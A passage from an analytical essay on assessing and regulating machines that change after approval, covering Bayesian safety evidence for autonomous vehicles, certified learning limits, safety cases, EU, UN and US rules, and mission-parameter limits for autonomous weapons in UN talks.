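Pooling different kinds of failure causes a related problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening in a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. They show that a record that combines these errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Their example log lists each decision separately, with the conditions and the type of error, and they suggest recording the software version too. Companies could publish totals by version and type of failure without revealing much about their software.

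### Conservative Bayesian inference

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to combine a driving record with what engineers knew beforehand. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete probability distribution over the possible death rates. Nobody can defend every detail of such a distribution, and those details can determine the answer when there are few or no deaths. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the analysis uses the distribution that fits them and gives the least favourable result.

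Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, perhaps because a simple, verified fallback backs up its learned software. In the worst case, the remaining 10% sits just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from a safe one by driving it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

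0.9 e^(−qn) / (0.9 e^(−qn) + 0.1 e^(−hn))

where h is the human rate and q is a hundredth of it. This reaches 95% at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, it takes 476 million.

So a great deal depends on a belief that the assessor formed before the car had driven anywhere. A company has a strong incentive to say 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the number on how many earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as intended, though learned driving software has only a short history to draw on.

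By the same formula, one death would raise the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a safe car would almost never kill anyone (the example sets a floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles), so a single death counts heavily against the car being safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that in practice the company might redesign the car after a death, which could make the fatality data obsolete.

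For an update, the assessor also factors in their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

Oddly, that last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the calculation includes no separate 90% belief about the new version and relies entirely on the comparison with the old one. More old miles hardly help, since at 80% confidence the formula requires at least about 160 million new miles, however long the old record is. Better evidence about the change itself would help.

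Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. They keep a separate belief for the new season, and in their example the old evidence helps modestly. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new season, adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. The 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones, and further old scenarios add less and less. They leave software updates to future work.

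All these results assume that each mile carries the same independent risk, which is only roughly true of real roads. The simple calculation that counts every old mile in full is still worth doing first. One of the researchers who revisited RAND's problem argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that such best-case calculations expose overoptimistic claims. If the evidence would be insufficient even with every mile counted, no argument about which miles are relevant can make it sufficient.

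### Measures that respond sooner

The 640 events needed to detect a 10% rise can be something more frequent than injuries, such as hard braking. If a fleet brakes hard once every thousand miles, it collects 640 such events in 640,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in little more than a day. Hard braking comes in clusters, so a careful analyst would wait for more events. Engineers call such measures leading indicators because they are supposed to change before the injury rate does.

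It is uncertain how well near-crashes predict injuries. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which Virginia Tech published in 2006, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes among human drivers, or about 11 near-crashes for each crash. Most of the crashes were minor, so the study is better evidence about minor collisions than about injuries.

An update to an adaptive system can also change the ratio between the indicator and the harm. If a new version fails to recognise some traffic cones, it brakes less often in construction zones, so the hard-braking count falls while the road crew's risk goes up. A version that brakes promptly for children near a kerb may have a higher count but be safer.

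Traffic violations can reveal faults that involve no braking, such as driving past a school bus, but few violations end in a collision. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to its school-bus fault. By the same logic as the rule of three, 12 violations without a collision are compatible with a collision in up to 22% of violations. That range is too wide to forecast injuries from a count of violations. A violation is still reason enough to act, because the car broke a rule written to protect someone.

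Disengagements, when a human test driver takes over, are a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues warn that relying on this measure gives companies an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of danger. Better software can also make test drivers more trusting and less alert, so they fail to take over when they should.

A company can test an indicator such as near misses by checking whether its past releases with more near misses also had more injury crashes. Outsiders would need the figures for each release to do the same. I would give such an indicator more weight for stopping an update than for approving one, since a sudden rise deserves investigation even if the indicator is only loosely linked to injury.

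### SafeAdapt

The conservative method requires confidence that a change has done no harm, and for some kinds of harm a proof can provide that confidence. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates in advance how far each weight in a neural network can move without making the network choose an action known to be unsafe. This resembles the cap on the drone's gain, but applies to several thousand weights at once.

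The main example is Frozen Lake, a simulated grid on which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into holes. The method first lists every square where some move could lead straight into a hole. At each of these squares, the network gives every possible move a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one.

Suppose three of the four moves at a square are safe and the fourth leads into a hole. If the safe moves have a combined probability above 75%, at least one of them has more than 25%, while the move into the hole has less than 25%. The agent therefore can't choose the hole. In general, with M safe moves, a combined probability above M/(1 + M) is enough to rule out an unsafe choice.

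Next, the method replaces each weight w with a range from w − a to w + a, and works through the network to find the lowest total that any combination of weights in those ranges could give to the safe moves. It then widens the ranges as far as it can while keeping that lowest total above the threshold at every listed square. The ranges form a box, and every combination of weights inside it is certified before any new training begins.

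The agent can then learn a new map with any standard training method. After each update, projection moves any weight outside its range to the nearest edge of that range.

Anisimov and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training without restrictions, and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered on the old task:

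penalty ∝ Σ (importance of the weight) × (change in the weight)²

The penalty discourages forgetting, but a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh it. The agents learned a second map with the holes in different places, and the researchers then put them back on the first.

| | Safe runs on old map, 4×4 | Success on new map, 4×4 | Safe runs on old map, 8×8 | Success on new map, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
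| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 30% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Fine-tuned agents learned the new map perfectly but fell into a hole on the old one every time. On the larger map, SafeAdapt gave up some performance on the new task, presumably because the certified box did not always contain a good solution. The comparison is a little unfair to EWC because the researchers list only one penalty strength for it. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safe behavior, though still without a guarantee. In a second game, where agents collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, agents trained with all three methods took safe routes on the old task, but only SafeAdapt's would have chosen safely in every risky position.

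The guarantee covers only the old task. It does not keep the agent out of the holes in the new map, during training or afterwards. For a car, the equivalent would be a proof that learning a new city has not worsened its behavior in the old one. That would be useful, but it would not protect pedestrians in the new city.

The method also needs a finite list of situations with every unsafe action correctly labelled, and no such list exists for a street. The labels cover only one step ahead, but at 36 km/h a collision becomes unavoidable many decisions before the car hits anyone. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield that checks further ahead, which seems the right direction. Their bounds also become looser in deeper networks, so the certified box for a full driving model might be too small to allow any useful learning.

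For hazards where the list is complete, the proof can make an assessor certain that the new version is no worse, which miles driven can't do. The old evidence then counts in full for those hazards.

### Keeping a safety case current

Most updates will come with a mixture of proofs, tests and driving records, which the company has to combine in its safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for such a case and for measurements, called safety performance indicators, that can show when part of it is wrong. Each indicator ties a claim to a threshold, and if the measurement crosses that threshold, the claim is no longer valid as written.

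Take the claim that the learning car can stop for a pedestrian in view at up to 50 km/h. It might rest on four smaller claims:

| Claim | What would refute it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian in view at least 30 metres away | A later first detection in the logs | A retrained detector or new cameras |
| The brakes take hold within 0.3 seconds | A slower response in the logs | New brake software or hardware |
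| The friction coefficient is at least 0.4 wherever the car drives | A lower measurement | A new city or season |
| The car never overestimates its grip | A stop longer than predicted | A new estimator or type of tyre |

At 50 km/h the car travels 4.2 metres before the brakes respond and 24.6 metres while braking at a friction coefficient of 0.4, for a total of 28.8 metres, just inside the 30. If an update slows the brake response to 0.4 seconds, the total becomes 30.1 metres and the main claim fails, even though the update didn't change the detector. Engineers therefore have to check how each change affects everything that depends on it, which might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault.

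Smaller claims are also much quicker to retest than a claim about the death rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that late detections occur in fewer than one encounter in a thousand takes 3,000 encounters with no late detections. A large fleet could collect those quickly, but 3,000 encounters outside one school would provide little evidence about the rest of a city.

This speed requires a complete argument. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may be ten metres away when she first comes into view, and the car could hit her even if all four claims hold. The case needs another claim about how fast the car passes places where someone could be hidden. In the Cruise accident, the missing claim was that the space under the car was empty. An incident that refutes none of the claims therefore suggests that one is missing.

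Some recent work builds this kind of doubt into the argument from the start. *Assurance 2.0*, which Salako and Muhammad cite, treats assurance as continuous and requires developers to write down possible "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim. Salako and Muhammad also describe a method that Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. Developers release a system in stages and, at each stage, calculate how much further failure-free driving the evidence so far supports. Exposure then grows with the evidence, which suits an updated system better than a single decision on release day.

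If a claim is refuted, the car's behaviour also has to change; otherwise the indicator only records the failure. When violations continued after Waymo's school-bus remedy had reached every car, the claim that the remedy worked should have lapsed at once. In the braking example, the company could keep the cars on the road by cutting their top speed to 48 km/h the same day. That would bring the stopping distance down to 28 metres even with the slower brakes, and the company could argue for 50 km/h again once it had fixed the delay.

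## Civil rules for machines that change after approval

Whether a company may release a software change without prior approval depends on the kind of machine and where people use it.

| Rules | Machines | Changes that need no fresh approval | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Factory and warehouse robots | Those the manufacturer planned and assessed beforehand | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
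| EU AI Act | Medical devices, toys and some other products | Those set out in the first assessment | Applies to these products from 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | Software updates that don't affect an approved system | In force since 2021 |
| US federal vehicle law | Road vehicles | All, since no approval comes first | In force |
| European aviation guidance | Aircraft | None to a learned model's weights in flight | Guidance |
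| US medical-device law | Medical devices | Those within a plan the regulator has authorized | In force since 2022 |

### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most machines with powered moving parts but excludes cars, aircraft and weapons. Delivery robots on pavements seem to fall partly outside it. It covers road transport that no other EU act regulates, but not the risks of circulating on public roads, which matter most to pedestrians.

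The regulation prohibits a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". It also prohibits any machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns to finish its rounds faster. The first rule stops it from taking a short cut through the canteen, but it could become dangerous without leaving its aisles. Say it takes 0.2 seconds to react, brakes at 2 m/s², and starts to stop when its scanner detects someone half a metre ahead. At 0.5 m/s, it stops in about 16 centimetres. If it learns to drive at 1.5 m/s, it needs 86 centimetres and hits the person. The second rule forbids that change. The manufacturer could comply by capping the speed at 1 m/s, at which the robot stops in 45 centimetres, and letting it learn freely below the cap.

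A more workable reading of "could" is that the manufacturer must show in advance that the whole permitted range is safe, as with the cap on the drone's gain. A literal reading would rule out almost any learning, because nearly every setting could contribute to an accident.

People must also be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times. The machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year. A log of safety software versions goes back five years. These records would help explain an accident, but they exist only so that a national authority can check compliance, and the regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them.

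### What counts as self-evolving

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The obvious reading is a machine that keeps learning in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term also covers models frozen after training. The law firm Gowling WLG seems to agree, since its *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) states that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need outside certification.

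The recitals partly support both readings. The European Union exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behavior line by line. The stated reasons for outside assessment include opacity and dependence on data, which apply equally to frozen models. The broad reading therefore fits the rule's purpose better, though it stretches the meaning of "evolving". It would also remove one incentive to freeze a model, because a frozen safety system would need the same outside assessment as one that kept learning.

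That assessment applies only to self-evolving systems that ensure a safety function. If a robot learns its routes with a neural network but relies on a conventional scanner and brake to protect people, the network doesn't need the assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to put the learning in one component and the protection in a simpler one, as in the safety filters and fallback controllers described earlier. This incentive is sensible as long as the simpler component can protect people on its own.

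Manufacturers may have to begin before the Commission settles the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the Commission had published four provisional chapters of its own guide, which won't be legally binding, but that the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations had asked for a delay, which for outside assessment of AI systems would last at least 24 months after the Commission's guide covers the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the delay. The industry's complaint about the missing definition is fair, but a delay tied to the guide would have no fixed end. It would be better to settle the definition quickly and keep the date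 for systems that clearly learn in use.

### Changes the manufacturer planned

Under the Machinery Regulation, a later change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the existing safety control system.

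So a planned change is never substantial, however large. As a safeguard, the manufacturer's original risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. A company that plans for its robot to learn speeds of up to 1 m/s has to assess the robot at 1 m/s before selling it. This works well when the plan is numerical. If the plan is only that "the robot will improve its navigation", it is hard to tell what the company assessed or which later changes fall outside that assessment.

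The third condition leaves another gap, because an unplanned software change that makes a robot somewhat more dangerous but requires no new guard apparently isn't substantial. The robot must still meet the safety requirements, and a manufacturer with an outside certificate has to report changes that may affect compliance. But a manufacturer that assessed its own robot would also judge the change.

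### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with systems that learn during use. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that performs a safety function in certain products. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. For systems that continue to learn, the same article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

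A powered leg brace, for example, can learn how its wearer walks. If the provider has documented that the motor's torque may adapt between 5 and 20 newton-metres, and has shown that the brace is safe throughout that range, a brace that settles at 15 needs no new assessment. If a later version can reach 25, the provider has to check whether the change affects compliance.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The car that learned to be assertive because pedestrians kept stepping back is a good example, since its own driving produced the data it learned from.

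But these articles don't apply directly to that car. The Act divides products into two lists. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the full high-risk rules apply to the first list, which includes toys and medical devices; for the second, which includes motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, lawmakers are to add AI requirements to each sector's own rules.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to the second list as well. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products on that list, and Articles 15 and 43 aren't among them. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus lists the provisions these requirements must reflect, including the section that contains the rule on feedback loops. Article 43 isn't among those provisions, so machinery will probably keep its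 own, narrower definition of a substantial modification.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in *Social Europe*, criticises the move, using the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. It argues that machinery now lacks equivalent AI rules until 2028. That is largely true of data quality and bias, but less so of adaptation, because the limits on learning and the outside assessment start in January 2027. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for products on the first list to the same day in August 2028, so moving machinery to the other list creates an additional gap only if the Commission misses its deadline.

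The Omnibus could also discourage improvements. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. A company could keep selling the same model of leg brace under the old rules for years, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. It is unclear whether changes that a brace learns by itself would count as design changes.

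### Road vehicles

Many countries, including those of the EU, approve each type of vehicle before manufacturers may sell it. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each release, it must check whether the update affects any approved system, such as braking or steering, and record the result. If the update would make the approval inaccurate, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before sending the update out. It must also make sure that vehicles can install the update safely and can return to the previous version or a safe state if installation fails.

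These rules suit fleet updates. The regulation treats an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and it uses identification numbers to link a vehicle's software to its approval. A car that revised its own weights overnight would produce no package to check. After a month, a fleet of 4,000 such cars could contain 4,000 different models under one identification number. The regulation doesn't ban such changes outright, but it would be hard to show that every car still matched the approved type. The regulation was not on the Council of the EU's list of UN rules up for amendment in June 2026.

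The newer rules cover self-driving vehicles. On June 24, 2026, countries voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* lists as number 185. According to the United Nations (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice issued in late July. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. The regulation should therefore enter into force in late January 2027, though UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month.

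The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under a second agreement, whose members include the US, Canada and China. Members of the first agreement recognise each other's approvals, but members of the second don't, and each has to put the rules into its own law.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main duties in the second version. Manufacturers need a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and they must monitor and report on their vehicles after release. The safety case would be the hardest duty to meet for a car that learned on the road. The manufacturer would have to argue that every version the car could become was safe, including versions nobody had tested. This is feasible if the car can change only a few parameters within set limits. For a whole driving network,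 it would take something like SafeAdapt's certified ranges of weights, which so far work only for simulated agents and require a complete list of known hazards.

The UN rules also require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, but it too would hardly limit updates to a car that is already much safer than a competent human driver.

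### Recall instead of approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA does not approve driving software before release. If a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it doesn't. States can require permits, as California does, but federal law lets a company change its driving software as often as it likes and would apparently let each car learn by itself.

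Companies can fix problems faster when they don't need a regulator's approval before each change. Waymo, for example, began installing its school-bus fix six days after approving it internally. But the public is exposed to a faulty change before any regulator has examined it.

The earlier calculation for updates can show when a review beforehand is worth the wait. With the same symbols (b for incidents prevented per month, p for the chance of a fault, c for the incidents a fault adds per month, T for the months taken to find it), a review that catches a share s of faults and takes D months prevents more harm than it causes when

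D < s × p × c × T / b

With the earlier figures (b = 0.06, p = 0.1, c = 1, T = 1.8) and a review that catches half of all faults, the limit is 1.5 months. For an urgent fix that would prevent one incident a month, the limit falls to less than three days. Prior approval therefore makes sense for ordinary improvements, but repairs to a known fault need a faster route. A regulator could let companies restrict their cars immediately, then review the repair while the restriction protects people.

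### Why aviation starts with frozen models

An airliner system whose failure would be catastrophic has to fail less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this in service would take three billion hours without a failure. If 25,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 40 years to reach that total. Aviation authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence from development, during which engineers trace each requirement to a test on an exact version of the software.

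A frozen model can fit into this system because its weights are one more fixed file, which engineers can test and copy unchanged to every aircraft. If a model kept learning in flight, part of its development would happen on board, with no engineer to check the data, and two aircraft of the same type would soon have different software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained before approval and then frozen. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE also started with frozen models in their joint draft, ARP6983/ED-324, which concentrates on those trained offline with labelled examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones and treats learning systems as the harder problem.

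At the end of 2025, EASA's guidance still did not extend to systems that learn in flight. The Omnibus has since widened the range of aviation rules in which the Commission must take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include the one on feedback loops, so rule-makers will have to consider systems that keep learning, but they don't have to approve any.

The restriction on adapting after approval seems right for airliners, which can wait for an approved update. It is a greater drawback when an aircraft is damaged in flight and its model no longer matches how it flies. Neural-Fly suggests a compromise because its network stays frozen while 12 coefficients adapt. Engineers could certify the network as a fixed file and the adaptation as a conventional controller with bounded parameters, but they would still have to show that the two are safe together.

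### Approving a range of changes in advance

US medical-device law has a more detailed method for approving future changes. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer may later make the changes it describes without a new application. The device must be safe and effective without any of these changes, so a company can't sell an inadequate product by promising that it will learn.

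The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts. The last column applies them to the learning car's estimate of grip.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What may change, and how far | The company may retrain the grip estimator each season; top speed and minimum following distance stay fixed |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release | The new version must pass a test on withheld data from four surfaces, then run in 5% of cars before the rest |
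| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together | Shorter stops in winter; a risk of late braking if the estimate is too high |

The protocol needs a numerical pass threshold. Suppose a new version of the estimator passes only if it overestimates grip by more than 0.05 in fewer than one stop in a thousand. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 recorded stops on each surface, or 12,000 in all, with no such error. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use.

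A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals, as well as central updates. But the more often a device changes itself, the more of the protocol has to run without people. A car that retrained its own estimator overnight would need access to the test data and a reliable way to reject a bad update.

The FDA's model specifies the evidence that must accompany each change in much more detail than the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance does. European regulators could ask for the same three parts without amending the Act.

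### Objections to change plans

A plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the company needed changes that it might not have listed a year earlier. If those changes had needed fresh approval, the most urgent repair would have waited while routine improvements went ahead under the plan. A broader plan avoids this delay, but the reviewer then approves changes without knowing much about them.

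Even a change that fits the plan can have effects elsewhere, as happened with Waymo's school-bus fault. A plan for retraining the cars' predictions might have required only better accuracy, and the faulty release could have passed. The FDA's impact assessment is supposed to consider how changes affect one another, but someone still has to anticipate situations like the one with the school bus. For cars, the protocol should therefore test the whole vehicle in a fixed set of dangerous situations, even if only one component has changed.

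Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to have errors 1% larger than the last, the errors can be 22% larger after 20 updates (1.01²⁰ = 1.22). Comparing every version with the one the regulator originally approved prevents this. US law applies a similar principle between products. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one has to compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA authorized, without any later changes made under the plan.

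Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by luck. Suppose each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If a company tries 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The company might not be cheating, since engineers normally try many versions. An outside assessor could reduce the risk by holding the test data, recording every attempt and replacing the data regularly.

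The company also checks each update against the plan itself, and it benefits if the update passes. In medicine, a doctor usually oversees how a device is used on a patient, and the FDA recommends that the device's labelling tell users about its plan. A pedestrian near an autonomous vehicle has neither protection. Before authorizing a plan for vehicles, regulators could require the company to publish the permitted changes, the pass mark and the result of each test, so that outsiders could check them.

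## Autonomous weapons in populated areas

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it chooses targets and attacks them without anyone approving each strike. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape and heat pattern of a tank, and attacks what matches. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

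International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. People using an autonomous weapon must make these judgments before launch, about attacks the weapon will select later. They can do this only if they can roughly foresee the weapon's effects, so they set mission parameters.

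### How mission limits make harm foreseeable

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy one armoured vehicle somewhere in a town. The number of civilian vehicles that it will mistake for the target is, on average,

expected false matches = civilian vehicles per km² × area × false-match rate

If a weapon covers an area of 4 km² with 50 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and wrongly matches 0.5% of them, the expected number of false matches is 50 × 4 × 0.005 = 1. A commander who sees that figure may well cancel the attack, or cut the area to 1 km², which lowers the figure to 0.25.

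Now suppose the weapon finds nothing and quadruples its search area on its own. The new streets contain vans and farm machinery that were not in its tests, so its false-match rate rises to 2%. The expected number of false matches becomes 50 × 16 × 0.02 = 16, and the commander never judged whether an attack with that many was acceptable.

A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage, but it doesn't make the remaining strikes accurate. A weapon that may strike only once can destroy at most one civilian vehicle. But if it attacks the first match it comes across, and the real target is somewhere in the area, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is about

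1 − (1 − e^(−m))/m

where m is the expected number of false matches.

| | Area | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance that a single strike hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the commander approved | 4 km² | 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| Wider area only | 16 km² | 0.5% | 4 | 75% |
| Worse recognition only | 4 km² | 2% | 4 | 75% |
| Both | 16 km² | 2% | 16 | 94% |

The longer a weapon searches, the more vehicles it checks, because traffic moves through the area. If half the vehicles in the original 4 km² leave every ten minutes and others replace them, a weapon that circles for an hour checks about 800 vehicles instead of 200, and the expected number of false matches rises from one to four.

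These figures are averages, and errors may cluster. If the weapon confuses its target with one model of delivery van that makes up 0.5% of the traffic, the average is still one van, but there might be twenty on the street outside the van depot.

Limits on the type of target can lower the false-match rate itself. They also address cases where the weapon recognises an object correctly but the object is no longer a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to civilian use before the strike. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier who is wounded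 or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. A weapon seems unlikely to recognise that change reliably from the air.

States disagree about whether to limit the number of engagements. In August 2026 the chair of UN talks on these weapons proposed deleting that limit from a list of control measures because the list already mentioned the scale of an operation. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September 1 debate, records the arguments. The Czech delegate said a defensive system facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times in a short time. Italy thought a limit could lead to a proliferation of systems. Egypt argued that the limit was one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said a weapon able to make unlimited attacks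 seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

Italy's objection has some force, because ten weapons that may each strike once can do as much damage as one that may strike ten times. That is a reason to set the limit for the whole operation rather than for each weapon. The Czech example doesn't require an unlimited number of strikes. A warship's crew could authorise a high number against incoming missiles, while a commander attacking one vehicle in a town could authorise a single strike.

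### The UN provision on weapons that change their own parameters

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

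GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of December 18, 2025) said that states should limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. A separate clause said they should ensure that a weapon couldn't "significantly" change its own mission parameters, for example through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The draft stated that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did.

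Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January consultation with observers were concerned about the word "significantly" and the reference to machine learning. A few also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after such changes.

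The qualifier leaves two gaps. One is that small changes add up. A weapon that widened its area by 10% at a time would quadruple it in 15 steps, and someone could argue that no single step was significant. As with repeated software updates, the remedy is to compare each change with what a person originally approved.

The other gap concerns what counts as a mission parameter. In the example of the town, the wider area and the poorer recognition each multiply the false matches by four. The area is clearly a mission parameter, but the way the weapon has learned to recognise a tank may not be, although changing it can do just as much harm. Later versions of the clause referred to both target and mission parameters, which helps if "target parameters" covers how the weapon recognises a target as well as which targets are permitted.

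By August 2026 the draft used "substantially" instead, and required a human to carry out or authorise any such change. This requirement applied only while the weapon was active in an operational context, but the chair proposed removing that condition, arguing that a weapon should never change its own parameters without approval. Germany agreed. Turkey wanted the condition back, and South Africa asked for flexibility because battlefields change quickly.

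New Zealand suggested "materially" so that the clause would also cover small changes that have a real effect. India asked how a substantial modification differs from any other. On September 3 the chair switched to "material" throughout the text, saying that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

"Material" is the better word if it is defined by effects, but otherwise it is about as vague as the words it replaced. For an attack in a town, a state could define a material change as any that might raise the expected number of false matches above the figure the commander accepted. Widening the area from 4 km² to 4.4 km² would then be material in a crowded town, where it adds to the danger, but perhaps not in an empty desert.

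The experts adopted their report by consensus, formally on September 4, although they stopped the clock and finished after midnight. The clause is paragraph 36(d) of the adopted report. Delegations were still changing the text on the last evening, so the adopted wording may differ from both the December draft and the September 3 version.

### Turkey's reading of paragraph 36(d)

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it understands paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, including functions for self-protection and navigation, according to the United Nations transcript. It also stated that the report creates no new legal obligations.

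Most adaptation is compatible with a strict limit. A drone that chooses its own route inside an approved area hasn't changed the area. It is harder to decide how wide the approved parameters may be. If a commander authorises attacks on "military vehicles" anywhere in a region for a month, a weapon could move from empty farmland into a market town without changing those parameters. The commander could hardly have foreseen the effects, despite having authorised the parameters.

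During the United Nations talks, Ireland argued that the longer a weapon operates by itself, the more time passes between a person's judgment of the situation and the weapon's attacks, and the less that judgment is worth. Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to give effect to their judgment throughout the operation. According to the transcript for the afternoon of September 1, Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which is impossible when an air-defence system has only seconds to respond. Germany suggested dropping the words "throughout the operation of the system".

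Short time limits would address much of Ireland's concern without requiring constant supervision. If the authorisation for a weapon over a town expires after 15 minutes, somebody has to look at the situation again before the weapon can continue. An air-defence system could have a longer authorisation, since its targets are missiles and it guards a fixed space that people can monitor for civilian aircraft.

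Earlier in the week, Turkey had suggested that a human could authorise "the subsequent use of the modified system" instead of the modification itself. This works well between missions, when someone can test the changed weapon first. During a mission, it could defeat the purpose of the clause if a commander could authorise the weapon's use in advance, without knowing how it would change.

### Jamming and deception

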